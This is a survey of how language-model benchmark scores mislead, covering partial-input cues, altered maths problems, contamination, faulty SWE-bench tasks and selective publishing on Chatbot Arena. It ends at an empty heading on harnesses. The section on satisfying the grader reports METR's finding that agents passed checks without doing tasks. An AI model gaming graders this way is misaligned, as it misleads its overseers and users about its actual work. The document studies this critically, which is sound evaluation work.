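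Adding a sentence lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published systems from 75.4 to 36.4. This is a worst-case figure, because the researchers tried up to five sentences per question on each system and kept the most damaging one. With one randomly chosen sentence, the average still fell to 46.6. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 in the worst case and to 89.2 with a random sentence. In an analysis of four of the systems, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

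The original scores were also a poor guide to which system would best withstand misleading text. The rank correlation between the original scores and the worst-case scores is about 0.45, and the two systems that did best with distractors had ranked fourth and seventh without them.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, trained BERT on multiple-choice reading questions that had been made unanswerable. On RACE-H, a set of exam questions with four options, BERT scored 64.7% after normal training, 51.5% after training without the passages, and 45.3% after training on the answer options alone. Results were above chance on all seven test sets. The test items were complete, so BERT may have used the passages to some extent by drawing on its pretraining. The scores therefore don't measure how much of the test a model could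 pass without reading the passages.

### What a partial-input test can establish

Researchers disagree about how much to infer when a model does well after seeing only part of each test item. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in inference benchmarks, treats this as a sign that models learn to exploit cues in that part. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) argues that the result shows that a cue exists, but not that models use it. A model that sees the whole item may reach its answers in another way, and the same caveat applies to Niven and Kao's result with a BERT model that saw only the warrants.

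To test whether models that see both sentences rely on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only program got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three such models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that these models rely heavily on the cues. The gap is consistent with that, but a model that simply followed the same cues as the program would have got nearly all the hard items wrong, so the best model must have made considerable use of the premise. Some of the gap may also exist because hypotheses with typical wording are easier for any reader.

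Changing an item and checking whether the answer changes is more informative. *Auditing Failure Attribution* tests models that judge where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. It moves a cue within the record of the attempt and leaves the error where it was, so that only the cue can explain a different verdict. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) proposed using altered items to test whether inference models that see both sentences really ignore the premise. They concluded that the models do not, and titled their paper *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*. By contrast, Niven and Kao's BERT mostly kept its answer when they reversed the claim. The two results are compatible because they concern different models and datasets, so the use of a cue has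 to be tested for each model and dataset.

If a model does poorly when it sees only part of the input, that doesn't prove the data is free of shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with an artificial version of SNLI that contains three copies of each item. Each copy has a different answer, and its premise is replaced with that answer. A model that sees only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, because the same hypothesis appears with all three answers. A model that also sees the premise can score 100% by copying the answer from it.

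Testing on the premise alone would expose that trick, so they devised another that no partial-input test can catch. They put one code letter in the premise and one in the hypothesis, and only the combination gives the answer. A with B means "true", while A with F and C with B both mean "false".

Feng and colleagues also looked for such cues in the real SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypotheses scored 70.1%. With the last noun of the premise added, it scored 74.6%, which closes 15% of the gap to a perfect score. One item it newly got right had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera". In similar training items, a child smiled at a camera in the premise and cried in the hypothesis, and the answer was "false". Feng and colleagues regard the extra word as useless to a human reader. That seems too strict for this example, since someone who knew that the premises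 were photo captions might also guess that a child facing a camera was smiling, although they would still be guessing the premise instead of reading it, as the task requires.

### How researchers build harder tests

One remedy is to edit existing items slightly so that the right answer changes, as Niven and Kao did by negating claims. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) calls a group of such closely related items a contrast set, and counts a model as consistent only if it gets every item in the group right. Consistency can differ between models with the same accuracy. On Niven and Kao's mirrored pairs, a model that ignores the claim and a model that guesses both score 50%, but the first is never consistent, while the second is consistent on a quarter of the pairs. After such edits, models can't rely on cues that stay the same when the answer changes, but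 the edits can also introduce new cues, because the people who make them have habits, as the original writers did.

Adding distractors, as Jia and Liang did, defeats systems that look for the sentence most similar to the question. But the distractors can also follow a pattern that a system learns. When the researchers trained one system on paragraphs with distractors, its score on the adversarial test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they then moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different invented answers, the score fell to 39.2. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the invented answers used in training.

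A third method is to have people write items that a particular model gets wrong. For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Nie and colleagues asked workers to write hypotheses that would fool a model, had other people check the answers, and repeated the process over three rounds with stronger models. Dynabench, a platform launched the same year, extended this approach to other tasks. Writers can find weaknesses that no researcher has thought of, and a shortcut that the model relies on no longer helps it score well. But the items reflect the weaknesses of that model and the tricks that writers found most effective against it.

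Automatic filtering works on a larger scale. SWAG, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a description, used wrong answers that a group of simpler programs could not tell from right ones. BERT, which was much stronger and saw the full items, solved the test easily. SWAG's successor, HellaSwag (2019), used BERT as a filter. Filtering removes the cues that the filter can detect, but may leave others and create new ones. Suppose that 1,000 hypotheses contain the word "no", and that 800 of them are false given their premises. If a filter discards those 800 as too easy, "no" becomes a perfect sign that a hypothesis is not false. Gururangan and colleagues warned of this effect and suggested balancing cues across the answers instead, although the logic puzzles show how difficult that becomes with several cues.

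In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to choosing test items because a model gets them wrong. This can remove items that test skills the model already has, including skills essential to the task. The remaining items are hard for that model, but they don't necessarily measure the ability any better.

An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Of 1,000 ordinary items, model A gets 50 wrong and model B gets 100 wrong. A researcher builds a harder test from the 50 items that A missed. If the two models' errors are unrelated, B will miss about 5 of them. On the new test, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%, although A makes half as many errors on ordinary items.

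The objection applies to one of Geirhos and colleagues' criteria for a good test of this kind, that most current models should struggle with it. The objection is much weaker against HANS or the mirrored arguments. Their makers started from a specific shortcut, worked out which items it would get wrong, and included matching items that it would get right. A low score on such a test is therefore evidence of how a model reaches its answers, and the test is equally fair to every model.

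## Do current models still fail when questions are altered?

Altered questions affect current models much less than they affected BERT. By late 2024, changing the names and numbers in school maths problems made almost no difference to the scores of GPT-4o, then a leading model. Adding irrelevant details still lowers scores, but a 2026 replication suggests that most of this drop comes from details a reader could think are relevant. Scores drop more when a small edit makes a problem need a different method, although such edits also make the problem harder. Many multiple-choice benchmarks still contain cues that let models pick correct answers without seeing the questions.

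### Hiding the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran a partial-input test on four openly available models, showing them only the answer options. They prompted the models with 5 to 25 solved examples and did no training, whereas Gururangan and colleagues had trained a program on partial items. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models clearly beat a rule that always picks the most common answer. LLaMA-2 did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above that rule.

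Memorisation was one of three explanations the researchers tested. They filled all four options with the right answer, so that only a model that had memorised the letter could beat guessing. They also tried leaving the options blank or removing them. Only one score across these tests beat the baseline, and only slightly. The models are therefore unlikely to have relied on memorised letters, but a model might still have recognised the wording of a right answer.

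In the next test, the models judged each option separately. They scored lower on ARC and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, than when they saw the options together, so they had probably been comparing options. For example, if three options are odd numbers and one is even, the even one stands out.

Finally, the researchers had the models guess the missing question and then answer it, which worked about as well as choosing directly from the options. Someone who reads only "the wooden one", "the metal one" and "both at the same moment", for example, might guess that the question is about which of two things heats up first. The researchers looked at 43 ARC items for which LLaMA-2 had picked the right answer and invented a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of them, the invented question meant the same as the original. Guessing a question takes knowledge,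 so a good score without the question may not come from superficial cues.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how well a model can be trained to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the options and right answers from part of each benchmark and tested it on the rest.

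| Benchmark | Score from options alone | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. These options lowered the chance level but seem to have introduced new cues, since the model covered 34% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on MMLU-Pro and only 19% on MMLU. Other researchers made GoldenSwag by removing many flawed items from HellaSwag. Prompted models score lower when shown only GoldenSwag's options than when shown only HellaSwag's, but the fine-tuned model scored higher (93% against 87%).

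These scores measure the cues in the data, not how models normally use them. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B without training it for the task, as testers usually do, it scored 23% from MMLU-Pro's answer options alone, compared with 41% after training. As with other partial-input tests, even the 23% score doesn't establish that the model relies on cues when it can also read the question.

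They propose removing the options. The model answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. They tested this on competition mathematics, where a program can verify free answers, and measured how well several graders agreed with the program. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A small model given the reference answer reached 0.97, while DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached only 0.72 without it. Multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the right option on problems it could not solve without options.

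Removing the answer options works only for questions that have one clear answer without them, which excludes items such as "Which of these statements is true?" Where it works, the test is closer to most jobs than multiple choice is, since a clerk who asks a model for a figure doesn't list possible answers.

### Changing names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 new problems, and tested 25 models on them. In a further version, they added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. These are some of the results:

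| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 20.4% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The researchers, most of them at Apple, concluded that the models probably imitate solution steps from their training text instead of reasoning. The third column supports this only weakly, because each original score is based on just 100 problems. A score of 87% therefore has a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way, almost as large as Gemma2-9B's drop.

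Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, allowed for that uncertainty and found no significant change for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new problems and one did better. Two of those four results are doubtful, because Mirzadeh and colleagues' table gives the basic and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B exactly the same score and spread on the new problems, and does the same for Llama3-8B. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and a copying error would explain why the basic Llama3-8B seems to score almost 14 points higher when the problems are altered.

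Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the openly available models. Because they had the answer to every item, they could account for the difficulty of each template, which makes real differences easier to detect. They found significant drops in 8 of the 20 models, compared with about one false positive expected by chance.

Part of the drop comes from larger numbers. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, but the template draws this number from between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers overall. When they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

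Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the models are accurate with numbers of this size. In Gemma2-9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. But if a solution needs four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for about 2 of the 8 points that Gemma2-9B lost.

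Some of the remaining drop probably reflects learned patterns. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, the effect appeared only with the original prompt format and was unrelated to the size of the numbers, and Długosz and colleagues found no other explanation. They tested only small models, none of them recent, so their results help to interpret the 2024 study but don't describe current models.

### One altered problem, worked through

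Changing the numbers in a problem leaves the method the same. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also includes small edits that make the original method fail. In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats.

There are (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120 ways to choose three people. Ten of these are groups of neighbours, one for each person who could be in the middle. The probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

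In the altered version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must have been a neighbour of both the first and the third. Order now matters, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possibilities. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present in either order. That makes 20 favourable cases, so the probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly noted that the three people must be sitting together, but then ignored the order and answered 1/12, the solution to the original problem. When the researchers repeated the question 20 times, it answered correctly half the time. They attributed 30% of the mistakes to this reversion to the original problem. The model could evidently solve the altered problem, but not reliably, which a single attempt would not have shown.

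Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, and recruited twelve PhD students to edit them in both ways. They tested 18 models, including three reasoning models (the first three in the table), which write out their working at length before they answer.

| Model | Original | Edited, same method | Edited, different method |
|---|---|---|---|
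| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The reasoning models' scores hardly changed when simple edits left the original solution method valid. MetaMath, by contrast, is an example of memorisation. On problems from MATH's published training set, its score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% after the simple edits. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after.

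The last column is harder to interpret because the annotators deliberately made those problems harder, so even a pupil who understood everything would probably do worse on them. The researchers read 20 of o1-mini's wrong answers to problems whose easier versions it had solved. They attributed eight of them to memorisation, such as applying the old method without checking that it still fits. With so few answers this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that difficulty did not cause all of a strong model's errors.

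### Adding irrelevant details

In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Adding the extra clause lowered scores far more than changing the numbers did, and Ivanova and colleagues found the drop significant for every model. Seeing eight solved variants of the same problem without the clause helped some models a lot, but others did about as badly as before.

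Some clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the one about the small kiwis. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The official answer counts the donated items, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left them out, which is a fairly natural reading given the word "if".

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much such ambiguity matters. Apple had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the post's author had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 problems, then tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 itself. With all the clauses included, scores fell about as much as in the original study. But GPT-5.5, asked to pick out the clauses that were truly irrelevant, judged that only 117 were. On the problems with those clauses, scores fell by 0 to 2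 points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

The 2024 study also tested GPT-4o, and its drop disappeared too, so the reason is probably the choice of clauses rather than progress between 2024 and 2026. Some of the rejected clauses do change the problem. In one, for example, three of a player's baskets counted for two points instead of three, so the models were right to take it into account.

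The replication is weaker evidence that models can ignore misleading details. GPT-5.5 may have rejected the very clauses that tend to mislead language models, including some that a careful person would ignore. For example, it rejected a clause about an item being on sale for €12 last month, which shouldn't affect today's total. A second model accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. The drops in score also vanished with the second model's selection, but the two models often disagreed. With 117 problems and a score around 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a small real drop could have gone unnoticed. Human readers would be better judges of which clauses are irrelevant.

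Both kinds of failure matter at work. Real requests contain many details that are irrelevant to the answer, and others whose relevance is unclear. A good assistant would ask about the unclear ones, but asking earns no credit on a benchmark that accepts only one number as an answer.

### What does a drop show?

If an altered item is ambiguous, unsolvable or harder, a model can lose points without having used a shortcut. This concern applies to both the irrelevant clauses and the harder competition problems. The mirrored argument test mostly avoids it because each altered item keeps the same reason and two warrants.

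People may find the altered questions harder too, so it helps to compare models' scores with human scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that new names would not affect a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they did not test any pupils. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) note that people did better on the 2025 AIME competition problems than on those of 2024, while models did worse. If the newer problems were no harder, the models may have seen the older ones in training.

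The drop also has to be larger than sampling noise. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula gives error bars that are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case where a model gets 0 out of 25 items right, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though a model with a true success rate of 11% would get that score about one time in twenty.

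A drop that was real in older models may not appear in newer ones. Bowman warns in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) against citing the failures of outdated systems as if they applied to current ones. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* criticises people for doing this in 2026 by sharing the 2024 results as though they described the latest models. A model that copes with new names in school maths may also still fail on some other alteration that nobody has tried on it.

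If a drop passes these checks, its size matters. Gemma2-9B's score fell from 87% to 79% when the names and numbers in the problems were changed. Guessing almost never produces the right number in these problems, so even if memorisation explained the whole loss, the model kept about nine tenths of its original success. That is compatible with a real but imperfect ability. BERT's fall from 77% to 53% on the mirrored arguments is not compatible with one, because 53% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

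Mirzadeh and colleagues reject this tolerant reading. In a later version of their paper, they accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but argue that averages are the wrong thing to compare. They say that anyone who understood a problem would, apart from rare slips, solve it again after the names were changed, and Gemma2-9B often doesn't. This is a good argument that the model is unreliable, which matters to a buyer whether or not the model can reason. It is a less convincing argument that the model can't reason, since a real ability can still fail some of the time.

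### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, altered puzzles by making them larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The others were Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The models had to list their moves, and a program checked them.

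Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that don't write out long reasoning, giving each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and neither solved any of the large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, these models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. The researchers concluded that the reasoning models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

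*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus, replied to Apple's paper within days. Its best point concerns River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple's program counted every attempt at those sizes as a failure. Lawsen adds that the models got zero for correctly recognising that the puzzle was impossible, but shows no answers in which they did. The flaw doesn't affect the results for up to five pairs or for the other three puzzles.

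The larger Hanoi puzzles are solvable but much longer, and a model must get every move right. Suppose that a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, and never corrects an error:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a list without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The score collapses even though the model's skill at each move stays the same. People would probably also make mistakes if they had to write out 511 moves without a board. The collapse therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped understanding the puzzle, but the calculation doesn't explain why the models wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles grew.

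Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short even when they had room to continue. Apple allowed 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. At about 10 tokens per move, that is enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Most models failed before nine disks, where the list takes only about 5,000 tokens, so the limit itself can't have caused those failures. Lawsen quotes an answer from someone else's replication in which the model stops to avoid making the list too long, but one example can't show how often this happened.

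Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, but acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics. Apple had tested only one of the four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result suggests that a model can know the method and still fail to carry it out step by step. It is weak evidence about planning, because this program is a standard exercise in programming courses and the models have probably seen it many times. Lawsen doesn't discuss Checker Jumping either, where length is less likely to explain the failures because ten checkers of each colour need only 120 moves, compared with 1,023 for ten disks.

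Sampling noise can't explain the collapse, since a model that still succeeds even a third of the time is very unlikely to fail all 25 attempts. The best-supported conclusion is that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long, exact solutions in one go. That would be a serious weakness in a job that consists of such work, but a much smaller one in a job where the model can write and run a program.

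## What else can raise a score without raising ability?

A score can mislead even if the items contain no cues. The model may have seen the answers in training, the items may be faulty, the model may satisfy the grader without doing the task, or the developer may publish only its best result. The harness, meaning the software and settings around the model, may also suit some models better than others. In September 2026, changing the harness raised one model's score on a set of puzzle games from 63% to 99%. Some of these problems can also lower scores, so correcting for them doesn't always reduce a score.

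### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Benchmark makers often publish their items on the internet, where developers collect much of their training text. A model that has memorised an item can repeat the answer without working it out, so its success on that item doesn't predict how it would do on a new one.

Even when test items are kept secret, their source material may be in the training data, as *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out. For example, a model may have been trained on text about a court case before anyone wrote a question about it. That is a flaw in a test of legal reasoning, but not in a test of legal knowledge, which should reward such recall. The paper also counts new items that follow a familiar template as contaminated, and cites Mirzadeh and colleagues' altered maths problems. That stretches the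 term, since people also learn mathematics from many similar problems.

Testers can search the training data for the benchmark's items, but this misses paraphrases, and most developers of leading models don't release their data. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews methods that need only the model. In one, testers prompt the model to reproduce parts of the benchmark word for word. Another compares the probability the model gives to the items in their published order with the probabilities it gives to random orders. If the published file wasn't in the training data, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of getting a higher probability than each of 99 random orders. This is a sound statistical test, but it can't detect items that appeared in the training data separately or reworded.

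Some contamination detectors do little better than guessing. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested detectors on a model that was deliberately trained on benchmark items and then trained further to reason better. It measured how often each detector rated a contaminated item as more suspicious than a clean one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Across six benchmarks, three detectors averaged between 51% and 56% before the further training and between 50% and 57% after 64 steps of it. A detector of another type, which uses a reference for comparison, still reached 88% after those steps.

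Testers can also measure the effect of contamination by writing a new test of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers at the company Scale AI produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, which the researchers kept private. The researchers matched the new problems to GSM8K in number of solution steps and size of answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems or 4.4 of the new ones. Other people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The new problems were therefore very similar to the old ones and no harder.

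The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 points. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude, dropped little or not at all. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops (rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. But even for Phi-2, which lost 6 points, contamination accounted for only a minor part of the score, since the model still solved more than half of the new problems.

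A model whose score doesn't drop on new problems may still have seen the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company had kept the old problems out of the training data for that model alone. They suspect that the model had become good enough to solve new problems as well.

Much newer models also show signs of contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on multiple-choice items with one answer option hidden. The models guessed the hidden option far more often on three older benchmarks than on newly generated items. They still guessed some of the new ones, which the researchers attribute to patterns in the options, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the item.

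The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers widely used to compare coding models. Each task is a problem that a human programmer has already fixed in one of twelve public software projects, and those fixes have been public for years. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its own fix counts as correct if it passes tests hidden from the model, whether or not the project's maintainers would have accepted it.

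OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether models remembered the fixes. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 reproduced one exact fix when given a short piece of the task description, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of another from the task's identifier alone.

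OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model remembered, and a model that can recite a fix when pressed may not use it when solving the task. However, GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a parameter name that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had a parameter with that name. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, and the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. Memory could therefore explain a gain as large as that rise, although OpenAI doesn't show that it did.

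### Faulty items

Those 31 tasks were nearly impossible because they were faulty. OpenAI had reviewed 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers checked each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details the description didn't specify, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

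Faults like these mostly lower scores, because they cause the grader to reject correct work. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected, which a model often failed and which are therefore likely to have more faults than the rest of the benchmark. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other task but none of these would score just under 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. As models approach that limit, they can gain further points mainly by guessing unstated requirements or remembering them, so faulty tasks can give an advantage to a model that has seen the answers.

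An earlier review found fewer faults. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole set was faulty. OpenAI reviewed more tasks, with more reviewers for each. Both reviews focused on tasks that models failed, so they would have missed most tasks whose tests accept a wrong solution.

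OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them faulty, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 faulty. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty.

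The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but at most 531 are sound by the first count and 482 by the second. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 faulty tasks, or 105 if the engineers were right. Some faulty tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, which raises scores, but the two reviews found only about 30 and 69 of these. So the model must also have passed some tasks with unfairly strict tests or misleading descriptions, through a lucky guess, an educated guess or memory.

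Correcting faulty problems raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the new version and that their order remained similar. The old scores had understated the models' mathematical ability but were still a reasonable guide to which model was better.

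### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

On many programming benchmarks, the model works as an agent, meaning it takes a series of steps and can run programs. An automatic grader usually checks the result. Agents sometimes satisfy the grader without doing the task, and the score then counts a failure as a success.

Testers who notice that an agent has satisfied the grader improperly have to decide how to count those runs. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves four, fails two and improperly satisfies the grader on the other four. Its success rate is 40% if the testers count the improper runs as failures, 67% if they leave them out, and 80% if they count them as successes.

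This choice had an enormous effect on the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the model's "time horizon" for software tasks. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of improper runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
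| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the improper runs removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for a model this strong. METR detected improper behaviour more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It considers none of the three estimates robust, and instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

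METR's standard method counts improper runs as failures. This may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks properly. But it is the best of the three methods for estimating usefulness, because someone who needs a working program gains nothing from one that merely satisfies the tests, and may lose more time on it than on an obvious failure. The estimate would still be too high if METR failed to detect some improper runs. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often improper runs occur, so the rate in a company's own work could be quite different.

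### Publishing the best of many results

A developer can raise a published score by testing several equally good versions of a model and publishing only the highest result. Suppose the developer tests ten versions, and their scores differ only because of normally distributed measurement noise. Each version has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50. The highest score is therefore more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average in about half of cases. The expected gain is also about 1.5 standard deviations.

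Developers had the opportunity to do this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, such that

P(A wins against B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

On the Arena, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes that aren't ties. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena let some developers test many versions privately and choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had models on the Arena, but they disclose this and explain how they identified the private versions.

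To measure the noise, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The best of ten identical models would therefore score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. A 22-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of votes, which is a small difference in quality but enough to move a model up several places.

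In practice, versions differ in quality, and choosing the best one is a normal part of development. Suppose the versions' true scores and the noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14, and the highest-scoring of ten versions appears about 22 points better than the average. Half of that lead is real, and the other half is luck that would disappear in a new round of votes. Users benefit from the real half only if they get the version that was ranked, which the Arena did not guarantee.

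Singh and colleagues did not have the final scores of Meta's private versions, so nobody can calculate from their data how much Llama 4 gained. The size of the effect is also unclear from their simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another, although more versions should give a larger gain. They recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit the number of private versions.

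### The harness

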